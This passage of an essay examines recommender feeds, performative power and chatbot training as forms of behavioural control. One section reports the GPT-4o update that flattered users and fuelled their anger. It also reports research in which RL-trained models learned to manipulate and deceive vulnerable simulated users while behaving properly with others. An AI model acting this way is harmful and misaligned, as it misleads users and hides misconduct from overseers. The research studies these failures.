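A system that maximises the next view picks calm in both rounds, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. A system that maximises the total over two rounds picks outrage twice, because the first item gets slightly fewer views but makes the user more responsive to the second. The gap grows with time, and after ten rounds outrage has got 7.7 views against 6.0 for calm. The software needs only data showing that one sequence gets more views than the other, and can learn this without any concept of outrage.

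*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) defines an auto-induced distributional shift as a change that a learning system causes in its own future data, for example by changing its users or driving some of them away. It calls an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's results, *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if it actually does so. In the example, the incentive to show outrage is present for both systems but not revealed to the one that counts only the next view.

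Making the software short-sighted doesn't rule out steering, though. If a user has already seen an outrage item somewhere else, her probability is 0.8, and the short-sighted system will pick outrage too. It has no incentive to create the new taste, but it will serve that taste once it exists. A company could also run an A/B test of an all-calm feed against an all-outrage feed for two rounds, get scores of 1.2 and 1.3, and keep the outrage feed. Neither version plans ahead, but the company has chosen between them by their longer-run results. Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect when they put a short-sighted learner inside an outer process that selected for longer-run results. Their environments were extremely simple and built so that a system would pursue any incentive revealed to it, so the tests show that the effect can happen, but not that any commercial feed has it.

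X's published score is closer to the short-sighted system. It adds up a user's predicted reactions to the post in front of her and has no explicit term for how that post might change her tastes by next week. The closest thing to one is the weight for following an author, because a follow brings her more of that author's posts later. The formula doesn't show how X's staff choose the weights, though. If they compare versions by how much time people spend on X over a month, the weights will still take longer-term effects on users into account.

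Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to detect the problem before anyone deploys a system. Their method learns how users' preferences change, predicts how a new recommender would change them, and penalises the recommender for unwanted changes. They tested it on simulated users, with both a short-sighted recommender and one that used *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. With the penalty, both recommenders caused changes much closer to those that Carroll and colleagues had defined as safe.

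That definition is the difficult part. Carroll and colleagues compare the predicted preferences with those a user started with and those she would have developed under random recommendations. Neither baseline is obviously right. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender has moved away from her starting point and may be glad of it. A random feed would also change people, though without favouring any direction. Still, having a baseline makes it possible to estimate how far a recommender has moved someone, which an engagement score doesn't measure. Carroll and colleagues hope others will apply the method to real user data, but nobody can observe a person's true preferences to check the estimates.

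### Hypernudges and performative power

The legal scholar Karen Yeung called this sort of steering a "hypernudge" before X published any code. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) argued that large-scale data analysis can work as a form of regulation by design. Yeung set aside software that makes decisions by itself, such as automatically refusing a loan, and looked at software that guides decisions people still make for themselves. According to the abstract, such software finds correlations that nobody could otherwise observe and uses them to shape the information a person sees, so as to channel her attention and choices in the direction the choice architect prefers.

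An ordinary nudge, such as the cafeteria's bowl of fruit, is the same for every child and stays in place until someone moves it. A *hypernudge* adjusts each person's surroundings as her behaviour changes, sends data about her back to the designer, and takes account of trends across the whole population. X's feed fits this description well because it contains many small nudges, such as the order of posts, which the software rearranges after each response. A user can still switch to the Following feed with a tap, so in the strict sense she keeps her freedom to choose. The concept is more useful for describing how a feed works than for measuring how strongly it affects users.

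For that, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a quantity that they named *performative power*. It is the largest average change that a firm could cause in its users by any action open to it:

P = sup over actions f of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here the sum runs over U, the set of users. The term z(u) is the data about user u, such as how many minutes she watches, if the firm changes nothing, and z_f(u) is the same data if the firm takes action f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. "Sup" means, roughly, the largest value that any action can reach.

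Suppose a feed has four users and the company could make one of two changes. The first would alter their daily viewing by 10, 0, 20 and 10 minutes, an average of 10. The second would alter it by 5 minutes for each user. The company's performative power over viewing time is the larger average, 10 minutes. It has this power even if it makes neither change, because the definition concerns what the company could do.

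The idea comes from research on predictions that influence what they predict, which *Performative Prediction* (2023) surveys, starting with work by economists in the 1950s. A feed's predictions can become accurate because the model has learned what a user likes or because the feed has changed her to fit the prediction. Performative power measures how much a firm can change its users in this second way. The survey also discusses using this measure in antitrust investigations, where the usual evidence about prices is of little help if a service is free.

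The number doesn't measure whether a change is bad. A feed that persuaded everyone to go to bed earlier would also score highly. The number also depends on which distance one chooses, since a firm might have a lot of power over viewing time and very little over political opinions. Measuring it requires an experiment that compares what users do with and without a change. Platforms run such experiments all the time, but outsiders rarely can.

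### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot writes its answers instead of ranking other people's posts, but its training can involve a similar score. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. Part of the reward can come from human approval, such as a thumbs-up on a reply.

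Training a chatbot on user ratings can produce *sycophancy*, which means flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy. Suppose users ask for opinions on weak business plans, and half give a thumbs-up to honest criticism while 70 percent give one to praise. Training on those ratings makes praise more common. The developers haven't asked for flattery, and the users may not want it either, even though they tend to rate it well in the moment.

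Something like this happened on a large scale after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Small A/B tests had suggested that users liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

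Outsiders can't check OpenAI's diagnosis by rerunning the training with and without the extra reward. The company's first explanation, which the software developer Willison (2025) called "relatively thin", was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A compliment pleases at once and any harm from it comes later, so the short-term focus was part of the problem here, whereas the short-sighted system was the safer one in the example with calm and outrage. A longer horizon would help only if the reward measured something that users would still endorse later, because a system rewarded for months of frequent use could learn to make people dependent on it.

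Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens if developers push this kind of training further. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings modelled on practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned extreme ways to win approval, including manipulation and deception. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

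That makes the behaviour hard to catch. If 2 percent of all conversations contain manipulation, a developer who reads 50 chosen at random has about a 36 percent chance (0.98^50) of seeing none. Overall approval ratings wouldn't reveal it either, because the manipulated users give good ratings. Williams and Carroll also tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

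The experiment used simulated users and deliberately made some of them vulnerable, so the 2 percent figure does not estimate how many real people a chatbot could manipulate. The GPT-4o update involved real users, but it was a much milder case, and OpenAI reported that the model flattered users in general rather than targeting a vulnerable few. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. It also conceded that a single default personality could not suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT every week.

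## Why call it control rather than neutral design?

OpenAI did not have to ask users before releasing the flattering version of ChatGPT or withdrawing it, though they could complain. A software company would call this product design, whereas Frischmann and Selinger would call it something closer to control. The word matters because people expect anyone who controls others to justify it, but usually expect a designer only to make something that works.

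### The argument in four premises

The argument below is a reconstruction that combines Frischmann and Selinger's claims with those of three other critics of technology. Frischmann and Selinger don't set out their case for "control" as a formal argument.

1. Design predictably changes what people do.
2. Operators select designs by measuring which ones serve their own goals.
3. The people affected can hardly see, contest or escape the selection.
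4. Whoever can steer others in this way without answering to them controls them.

It follows that the operators of such designs control the people who use them. The first three premises are about technology and the companies that run it, so evidence could support or undermine them. The fourth is mostly about what "control" means.

**Design changes behaviour.** In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) argues that a tool's designer can settle who gets what before anybody uses it. He takes seriously, but rejects, the common view that tools are neutral and that only their users do good or harm. He summarises that view as "We all know that people have politics; things do not," and notes its concern that blaming the hardware can distract from the people responsible.

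Winner's best-known example is about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. He relies on a biography of Robert Moses, the official who built them. According to the biography, Moses wanted to keep out twelve-foot-tall buses and the poor and Black New Yorkers who might have ridden them to Jones Beach. For drivers, the parkways were ordinary roads, even though the height of the bridges limited who else could use them.

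The story may not be true. The sociologist Bernward Joerges argued in 1999 that it was largely a legend, partly because the parkways didn't admit buses anyway. *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology* (De Filippi and Hassan, 2018) cites him for the broader point that a technology's effects depend on how people adopt it. Winner gives another example. In the mid-1880s the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II added moulding machines to his Chicago factory for about $500,000. They made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled men could run them, so McCormick no longer needed the skilled workers who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

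Winner also discusses technologies that may require a particular kind of politics, such as the atomic bomb, which needs a strict chain of command. The argument about digital design doesn't depend on this stronger claim. A feed or a video player could easily work differently, so it makes sense to ask who chose its design.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig applied a similar idea to software. According to De Filippi and Hassan's summary, he thinks four forces regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means code. Code differs from law partly in when it acts. Courts deal with people after they have illegally copied a song, whereas copy protection stops them from copying it. It usually also blocks legal copying, such as for teaching or parody.

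Lessig (2000) uses proof of age as an example in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*. An adult who shows a driving licence to prove her age also reveals her name and address. A website could accept a certificate that proves only her age, or one that reveals everything about her. Both systems would keep children out, but only the first would protect her privacy, so it is hard to call the choice between them neutral. Lessig's examples are mostly barriers that stop people, such as password screens. A feed only makes some things easier to find than others, so the premise there has to be that design changes how likely people are to do something.

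**Operators select what works for them.** This premise owes most to Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School. Her definition of *surveillance capitalism* includes an economic logic that subordinates the production of goods and services to "a new global architecture of behavioral modification" (*The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, 2020). In her account, given in the Harvard Gazette interview *High tech is watching you* (2019), companies collected data to predict what people would do and sold the predictions to advertisers. Competition pushed them to make better predictions, which they found required intervening in behaviour. Zuboff says they learned to "tune, herd, and condition our behavior" towards whatever was most profitable.

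Companies routinely run A/B tests, which is good evidence that they select designs by measuring behaviour. It is less clear that they change behaviour to make their predictions come true. A simpler explanation is that a company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, and that is enough to support the premise that companies choose designs for their effect on behaviour.

People who design online communities also talk about changing behaviour. In *Building Successful Online Communities*, a standard text on the subject, Robert Kraut and Paul Resnick aim to identify "levers of change" that a designer can choose deliberately (quoted in Frey, Keegan and Krafft, 2019, *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*). They list eight, including what a site highlights, how it rewards and punishes members, and what it lets each member do. They answer the charge of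 social engineering by appealing to a moral duty to build communities that work well, and they leave readers to judge which goals are worth pursuing.

Frey and colleagues object that these readers are the people who run the sites, so the members get no say. They admit that this objection may sound unfair. Kraut and Resnick do recommend that members help make rules, and they may have been thinking of small groups with little at stake. But their main reason for participation is that people comply better with rules they consider legitimate, and Frey and colleagues point out that a suggestion box might achieve that. The talk of levers shows how some designers see their work but doesn't show that the levers have much effect. Kraut and Resnick also say a design can serve members' goals, so premise 2 won't be true of every operator.

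**People can hardly see, contest or escape the selection.** Zuboff compares users to people behind whom a one-way mirror hides the observer; they couldn't object because they didn't know companies were watching them. She cites a ProPublica report that breathing machines for people with sleep apnoea were secretly sending data to health insurers, which could use it to justify paying less. She also argues that people can no longer avoid these systems, since they need the internet to deal with the tax office or a doctor. In New Labor Forum she describes the result as "extreme asymmetries of knowledge and power". Lessig likewise argues in *The Laws of Cyberspace* that only hackers, not ordinary users, can choose whether to obey code.

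Users can sometimes see, contest or escape a design without being able to do all three. X has published the weights in its ranking formula, so users can see them but have no say in setting them. A streaming subscriber can cancel at any time but doesn't know which experiments she has taken part in.

**Steering without accountability is control.** Frischmann and Selinger come closest to this premise when they write that "we're being conditioned to want to obey". The word "want" matters because people whose surroundings have shaped their preferences may feel perfectly free, whereas people who obey a threat know that they are obeying. Their example is the New York Times technology writer Farhad Manjoo, who described Amazon's Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant called Alexa, as well on its way to becoming his "household's brain". Frischmann and Selinger reply that Alexa also trains Manjoo.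 They think Amazon understood the effect of giving the device a human name and voice, since research suggests that both encourage people to bond with machines.

This vivid example doesn't show that Manjoo was obeying Amazon. He wanted something he had grown used to, and many people feel the same about a washing machine without obeying its manufacturer. Deciding whether his relationship with Amazon is different in kind requires knowing what control is.

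### Four meanings of "control"

The word has at least four meanings in this debate, and each needs a different part of the argument.

| Sense of control | What it means | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal influence | One party's choices change what another does | Design changes behaviour (1) |
| Feedback steering | An operator measures behaviour, compares it with a target and adjusts the design | Design changes behaviour (1) and operators select by measuring (2) |
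| Manipulation | An operator covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide | Design changes behaviour (1), people can hardly see how (part of 3), and it exploits a weakness |
| Domination | An operator could interfere with people's choices without answering to them | The operator could change behaviour (a version of 1) and people can hardly contest or escape this (part of 3) |

Causal influence is very common. Rain changes what people do, and so does a friend who recommends a restaurant. A thermostat, the usual example of feedback, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the number on the dial and switches the heating on or off.

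The definition of manipulation comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They think online manipulation can cost people money, but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy. They call an influence covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. The weakness that manipulation exploits might be a lack of information, a habit or a strong emotion.

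The philosopher Philip Pettit developed the idea of domination as part of a theory of political freedom. His example is a slave whose kind master never gives an order. Although nobody interferes with him, he isn't free, because the master could start interfering at any time without having to answer to the slave. An operator could therefore dominate people without changing anything they do, and without A/B tests or any other measurement.

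The meaning of premise 4 depends on what "control" means. If control is only causal influence, premise 4 follows from premise 1, and the part about accountability is unnecessary. If control is domination, premise 4 is close to a definition, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether people can contest or escape the operator's choices. A critic can easily prove control in the first sense and then write as though she had proved it in the second. For example, if users click a button out of habit, the design has influenced them, but it takes much more evidence to show that they have learned to obey.

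### Is autoplay control?

Suppose a video service has autoplay, which starts the next episode ten seconds after the last one ends unless the viewer presses stop. Viewers can turn autoplay off in the settings, but it is on by default. In this invented example, viewers average 2.3 episodes a night with autoplay and 2.0 without it.

Playing the next episode by default causes viewers to watch 0.3 more episodes a night. But a service that stopped after each episode would also influence its viewers, by the same amount in the other direction.

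Whether the default is feedback steering depends on how the service chose it. If the service copied a rival and never checked the results, it isn't steering anyone towards a target. Suppose instead that it tested countdowns of 5, 10 and 15 seconds, found that viewers watched an average of 2.2, 2.3 and 2.1 episodes, and kept the ten-second version to maximise viewing. That is feedback steering. A service could use the same method to find the countdown that the fewest viewers regretted the next morning. It would still be steering them, but towards something they want, so feedback steering is objectionable only if something is wrong with the target or with who chose it.

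Whether autoplay is manipulation is harder to judge. It takes advantage of inertia, which is a weakness in how people decide. But viewers can see the countdown, and most of them can guess why it is there. They can't see the test that produced it, although knowing about the test probably wouldn't help them much to understand why they are still watching. Ordinary autoplay is therefore a doubtful case under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition. A stronger case would be a service that secretly worked out when each viewer was too tired to resist and shortened the countdown then.

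In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation does not have to be covert. In one of his counterexamples, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. In another, an employee tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, with drinks because he wants the promotion they are both up for. Both are plausible cases of manipulation, and neither man hides what he is doing. A defender of the covert account could reply that these are cases of pressure or temptation, which the victims can recognise and weigh, but that reply seems a little strained for the alcoholic.

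Klenk proposes that manipulation is "careless" influence, roughly meaning that a manipulator picks a method because it works and doesn't care whether it gives the other person good reasons. Autoplay fits this account well if the service chose the countdown on viewing figures alone. A great deal of ordinary advertising fits too, and readers will disagree about whether that is a problem with the account or with advertising. Klenk also recognises that dropping the requirement that manipulation be covert makes it harder to distinguish from coercion.

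Autoplay is at most a weak form of domination. The viewer can turn it off only because the service lets her, and the service could remove that option at any time. But an unwanted episode is a slight interference, and she can stop it, cancel her subscription or join a rival. The domination would be more serious if a university put compulsory lectures on a single platform with the same autoplay countdown and gave students no way to object, because they would then depend on the people who set the countdown.

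### Somebody has to choose a default

Cass Sunstein, Thaler's co-author on nudging, replies to critics of choice architecture that it is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put the fruit somewhere, and a video service has to do something when an episode ends. He is right, so an objection to a particular design, such as autoplay, can't rest on causal influence alone, because every alternative would also influence people.

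Sunstein doesn't conclude that every design is acceptable, and the point about inevitability doesn't rule out control in the other senses. A service has to pick a default, but not necessarily the one that keeps people watching longest. It could ask all new subscribers which they prefer. Lessig similarly argues that when governments leave the internet alone, programmers still decide how the code will regulate people, so the only question is "whether we collectively will have a role in their choice". He would let the market develop first and then test its products against constitutional values, as courts test the laws that Congress passes.

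More practically, Frey and colleagues want digital institutions to have a "constitutional layer", which means rules about who may change the other rules and how. They draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources and found that institutions last longer and adapt better to local conditions when the people affected help to make decisions. A constitutional layer would leave a platform's influence on its users intact but weaken the case that it dominates them. Frey and colleagues concede that truly participatory institutions are difficult to design. A vote among hundreds of millions of users would also raise problems that a village managing a shared pasture doesn't have.

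### Users agree, and they benefit

Most people who use these products chose them, and many would hate to lose them. Frischmann and Selinger admit that they considered buying discounted Echo speakers. If a viewer knows what autoplay does and turns it on because she is ironing, it would be odd to say that the service is controlling her, since she is using it for her own purpose. Because she consents knowingly, the service isn't manipulating her, and if she can withdraw her consent whenever she likes, it isn't dominating her either.

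Consent through a default is much weaker than active agreement, because the user may never have thought about it. Frischmann and Selinger go further and argue that people's preferences are "increasingly manufactured rather than freely adopted". If that is true, even enthusiastic agreement proves little. But no amount of satisfaction could count against their claim, so it needs some independent way to tell a manufactured preference from a free one.

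The political theorist Ignas Kalpokas gives a more careful version in a review of *Re-Engineering Humanity* for the LSE. He takes two claims from the book, that users know less and less about what their tools do and that their consent becomes "less and less free" as the tools become more important to everyday life. Researchers could check both claims by testing what users understand and finding out what they lose if they refuse.

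Zuboff says every survey of internet users has shown that people reject these practices once they learn about them, which is some evidence of what informed users would choose. But surveys are a poor guide here, because the NameDrop experiments suggested that older people are less careful about privacy than they tell pollsters. Their behaviour isn't a perfect guide either, since it may just reflect how inconvenient the alternative is.

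Benefits are a separate matter from consent. They count against the claim that an operator's goals conflict with those of its users, but they don't rule out domination, because Pettit's slave benefits from having a kind master and is still dominated. Some of the benefits are also doubtful, such as those of the workplace wellness programmes that Frischmann and Selinger discuss, which often involve fitness trackers. The philosopher Gordon Hull and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argue that these programmes have routinely done little to improve health or reduce medical costs. They suspect that employers keep them because they teach employees to see illness as a personal failing that costs the company money. That would be a case of conditioning, but employers may also keep an ineffective programme because a vendor's sales pitch persuaded them.

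### Nobody intended the result

Frischmann and Selinger accept much of this objection. In their techno-social dilemma, nobody has to plan the bad result. Winner also says that a technology can have political effects without anyone plotting them. For many years, people who used wheelchairs couldn't get into buildings or onto buses, mostly because designers had neglected their needs.

Winner's longest example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut the cost of a ton of tomatoes by about five to seven dollars, but breeders had to produce tougher, less tasty varieties that could survive the machine. Each harvester cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use one. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s.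 Two researchers who studied the dispute concluded that the machine's developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner instead says that "the technological deck has been stacked" in advance to favour some people.

The harvester shows that a design can shift power from one group to another without anyone intending it. That isn't enough for control, since the researchers weren't controlling the growers who went out of business. Causal influence doesn't require intention, so the objection that an effect was unintended doesn't rule it out. Feedback steering still applies to whatever an operator measures. A service that maximises viewing time steers viewing time, even if the sleep its viewers lose is only a side effect.

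The objection is more serious for the two stronger senses of control, manipulation and domination. Klenk doubts that anyone can manipulate people by accident, and Pettit thinks of domination as a relationship with a person or group who could choose to interfere. A trend that nobody directs can't dominate anybody in this sense, though it may still do harm. Individual companies may manipulate or dominate their users, but it doesn't follow that "the system" does.

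This strengthens Riggio's complaint that talk of a slippery slope hides the companies behind it. He counts at least four uses of the phrase "this slippery slope that we are on" in the book's conclusion. Frischmann and Selinger explain that the gravity on their slope stands for "dominant logics", such as the drive to optimise everything for efficiency. But nobody can hold a logic to account, and a charge of control requires someone who exercises that control.

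Riggio describes a three-step business model in which companies make everyday tasks easier, spread their products through partnerships with governments and schools, and turn the resulting data into profit. This fits the argument better because it shows who selects designs and why. It also explains why Riggio is most enthusiastic about stopping third parties from benefiting under click-to-agree contracts, a proposal that Frischmann and Selinger treat briefly. He reads it as a ban on data mining, which would take away much of the information that companies use to steer people.

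His version is flawed too, because it makes everything look deliberate. He writes of an elite with "bottomless greed", but this doesn't describe the school officials who gave children activity watches because they were worried about obesity. They chose the product but had no financial interest in the children's data. The charge of control is more convincing if the critic makes it against one operator at a time.

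### People can leave

Users who dislike a service can leave, which gives the company a reason to treat them well. Frey and colleagues consider the same defence of designers who rule their online communities alone. If there are many communities and moving between them is easy, the designers have to satisfy their members or lose them. Frey and colleagues compared cases as different as cryptocurrencies and amateur servers for the game Minecraft, and found that this competition worked better in some than in others.

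The charge of domination would largely fail if people could easily leave large platforms, but often they can't. Frischmann and Selinger imagine a monarch who hates technology and bans everything made by Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Google's parent company. They suggest that most people would find this catastrophic, and conclude that plugging in is "almost a practical necessity".

That conclusion is too quick, because banning all five companies at once, as the monarch does, shows little about what people would lose by leaving any one of them. Cancelling a video service means losing a few programmes, but someone who leaves the network where her friends organise their lives may lose touch with some of them, even if a better network exists, because her friends would have to move too. Frischmann and Selinger compare this with suburbs built around the car, where nobody forbids people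 to walk to work but earlier decisions about roads and houses have made it impractical. Winner makes the related point that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, and lose much of it after they have spent money and formed habits around it.

Being able to leave has little effect on the other senses of control. A viewer who could leave but stays is still part of the service's experiments. Influence does run in both directions, because the service will change a countdown that drives subscribers away. But the company decides what to measure and which results count as success, so it keeps control even if users could be said to steer it. Similarly, the person who sets a thermostat controls the temperature of a room, even though that temperature determines when the heating comes on.

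### Small effects aren't control

A design that can change behaviour only slightly doesn't control it, just as a heater that can warm a room by only a tenth of a degree doesn't control its temperature, however good the thermostat. In the autoplay example, the service raised average viewing from 2.0 to 2.3 episodes, so most of what people watched had other causes. Kraut and Resnick acknowledge this limit. They accept that nobody can program people the way they program software, and claim only that a combination of social and technical choices can help a community reach its goals.

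One reply is that small effects add up. If a default changes what 1 percent of 100 million users do, it affects a million people. An operator may care only about the total, which it can predict quite accurately without knowing which users will change. This supports the claim that the operator steers a population, but not that it controls each member, because the other 99 million people did what they would have done anyway.

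The size of the effect matters a great deal when deciding whether to speak of conditioning and obedience, because those terms describe individuals. It matters less for manipulation, since someone can manipulate a person into a small purchase. Domination, like performative power, depends on what an operator could do, so a small effect today doesn't rule it out. But if nothing the operator could do would have much effect, people have little to fear from it. Experiments are needed to measure these effects, which may well differ in size between autoplay, ranked feeds and chatbots.

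### Does the idea cover everything?

One could object that techno-social engineering is too broad a concept to help anyone decide what to worry about. Kalpokas raises two related doubts in his review of Frischmann and Selinger's book. He says its claims may look "unabashedly alarmist" at first, although he finds the examples persuasive and leans towards thinking the alarm is justified. He also regrets that they call for a "new humanism" but leave it underdeveloped. Without a fuller account of what people should be like, it is hard to say which kinds of engineering are bad for them.

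The objection works against treating causal influence alone as control, because almost every design has some influence on behaviour. It is weaker against the full argument, because premises 2 and 3 distinguish cases that premise 1 groups together. All the designs below change what people do.

| Design | Does the operator select it by measuring behaviour? | Can people see, contest or escape it? |
|---|---|---|
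| A town's traffic lights | Often, by counting cars | Drivers can see them and vote out the council |
| A supermarket's shelves | Usually, by comparing sales | Shoppers can go elsewhere but rarely know why goods are where they are |
| The school activity watches | No, the district measured the children but did not adjust the watches | Families could refuse only with some difficulty |
| Autoplay on a video service | Usually, by comparing viewing time | Viewers can switch it off or leave but don't see the tests |
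| X's For You feed | The ranking responds to behaviour, but the formula doesn't show how staff choose the weights | Users can read the weights and switch feeds but have no vote |

The traffic lights involve a good deal of feedback. Engineers count cars and change the timing, and drivers have to obey. Few people would call this domination, since the council that runs the lights has to answer to voters. The activity watches are nearly the reverse, because they involved no optimisation but parents found it hard to refuse the school.

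The supermarket is a more awkward example for critics of digital design. Its shelf layout is much like autoplay, so anyone who calls one control should probably call the other control too. Frischmann and Selinger could answer that shelves aren't a hypernudge, because they don't adjust to each shopper. That is a difference of degree, and shelves differ more in this way from a personalised feed than from a ten-second countdown that every viewer gets.

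## Are people being made to behave like simple machines, and how could one tell?

A viewer who lets the countdown run may have decided she wants another episode, or she may not have thought about it at all. She watches the same number of episodes either way, so the difference doesn't show up in viewing figures. Frischmann and Selinger look for it with a *techno-social engineering test*, which they adapt from Alan Turing's test for intelligent computers.

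### Turning the Turing test round

Turing based his test on a party game. A man and a woman went into another room, and an interrogator tried to work out from their typed answers which was which, while the man tried to make the interrogator guess wrong. In Turing's version, the interrogator tried to tell a computer from a human. He predicted that by 2000 an interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. That took longer, but Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, when instructed to adopt a persona, for the human 73 percent of the time.

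People sometimes mistake other people for machines. At one Turing test competition, judges took Cynthia Clay, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a computer three times. At least one of them reasoned that no human could know so much about Shakespeare. In 2014 a writer for The New York Times rang American Express and suspected that the woman who answered was a machine. She was a person in India, and English was her second language. Frischmann and Selinger think the call centre may also have been to blame, because its script left her little room to sound like an individual.

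Studying such settings requires a clearer standard than "sounds like a computer". The standard used is an idealised *simple machine*, which the later chapter *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (2020) describes as "programmed and fully predictable". It follows its instructions and doesn't try to fool anyone. The human participants also have to behave normally, because otherwise a person could be mistaken for a machine, such as a car, by saying nothing.

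The test has two steps. The first is an experiment, real or imagined, to find out whether people in a setting behave so much like simple machines that a machine could replace them without significant loss. If so, the result is a "yellow light", and the setting deserves a closer look. The second step is to decide whether the setting is harming the people in it. If it is, the result is a "red light", which means stopping to find out how deep the problem goes and what the alternatives are. A "green light" means there is no problem.

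The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford complained that when a machine passes Turing's original test, everyone has to argue about what the result means. Frischmann and Selinger see this as the best thing about the test, because they want step one to start an argument about a technology and don't expect it to settle one.

### Arithmetic, random numbers, rationality and common sense

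In the arithmetic test, a program sends out harder and harder sums and judges from the answers which participants are machines. It can recognise people because they get tired and make mistakes. Someone who did neither, at least for five or ten minutes, would set off the yellow light. It would soon turn green, because the result would show only that she is extraordinarily good at sums.

The random-number test works similarly. Each participant produces a number every five seconds for ten minutes, 120 in all. A computer derives its numbers from a starting value and a formula, so an observer who knows both can predict them. People, unlike computers, avoid repeating themselves. A random series of 120 digits from 0 to 9 should contain about 12 immediate repeats (119 × 0.1), but somebody who feels that a 9 can't follow a 9 will produce far fewer. Matching the machine would mean very little because,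 as the legal scholar John Danaher points out in *Reverse Turing Tests* (2016), it might only show that the person knows a lot about randomness.

It would matter more if people resembled machines in their rationality or common sense, because they rely on both to decide what to do and to live with one another.

By rationality, Frischmann and Selinger mean choosing whatever best gets a person what she most wants. A simple machine does this every time, and people don't. The economist Maurice Allais found a famous example. Most people would rather have a certain $1 million than a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Let u(1) and u(5) be how much someone values $1 million and $5 million, and let nothing be worth 0. The first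 choice implies

u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5), and therefore 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5)

and the other choice implies

0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1)

They can't both be true, so a machine that maximised expected value in this sense would never make this pair of choices. A program that posed enough puzzles of this kind could reliably identify the humans.

Some departures from the model are errors, but others reflect well on people. Someone may stick with a hopeless cause because of what it stands for, or want a cigarette and wish that she didn't. Danaher adds that few ethical theorists approve of resolute utility maximisers. If people in some setting always chose as the machine would, Frischmann and Selinger would therefore want to know how the setting had affected them.

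In one thought experiment, a workplace nudges its staff so well that every decision they make is optimal. Output rises, accidents fall and nobody has to work there. The staff might be indistinguishable from machines only while at work, or they might stay that way after they go home. Even the lasting effect might be good for them, since it would help them make better decisions.

The test may also lead us to attribute behaviour to technology when it has another cause. The psychologist Keith Stanovich observes that the rational model fits best where life is hardest, as with subsistence farmers or animals surrounded by predators. A farmer who can't afford a single mistake would set off the yellow light because she is poor. The opposite problem arises with Danaher's example of American pension plans that enrol employees automatically. The employees get the rational result, but only because the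 plan relies on their laziness, so we can't tell from their choices how they reason.

Frischmann and Selinger follow the philosopher Gerald Erion in defining common sense as the knowledge and skill, including the use of language, that nearly every adult relies on in everyday life. They imagine Alice, who falls asleep in a taxi and gets out half awake in the wrong part of town. She could read the street signs, judge whether the area is safe and ask somebody the way. If she has a smartphone, she can just order another taxi. When one of the two writers posted Alice's problem on Facebook and Twitter, many people told her to use Uber, and it took several comments before anyone expressed surprise that nobody had suggested asking for help.

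They argue that people develop common sense by facing the same everyday problems and sharing what works. If a device solves a problem more easily, people are less likely to work out their own solution and pass it on. If devices solved all such problems, people would lack this part of common sense and in that respect be like simple machines. The last step is doubtful, and they admit that it needs a further explanation of how many small substitutions add up. But devices also create new problems. One reviewer of their work said that GPS had given her the confidence to drive to places she would otherwise have avoided, where she might need a different kind of common sense.

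### Free will and a wager

Frischmann and Selinger define free will as a person's "situated capability" to reflect on and determine her own beliefs, preferences, values and intentions. "Situated" means that the capability depends partly on her surroundings. On this definition, a school or a phone could strengthen or weaken free will, whatever physics implies about the universe.

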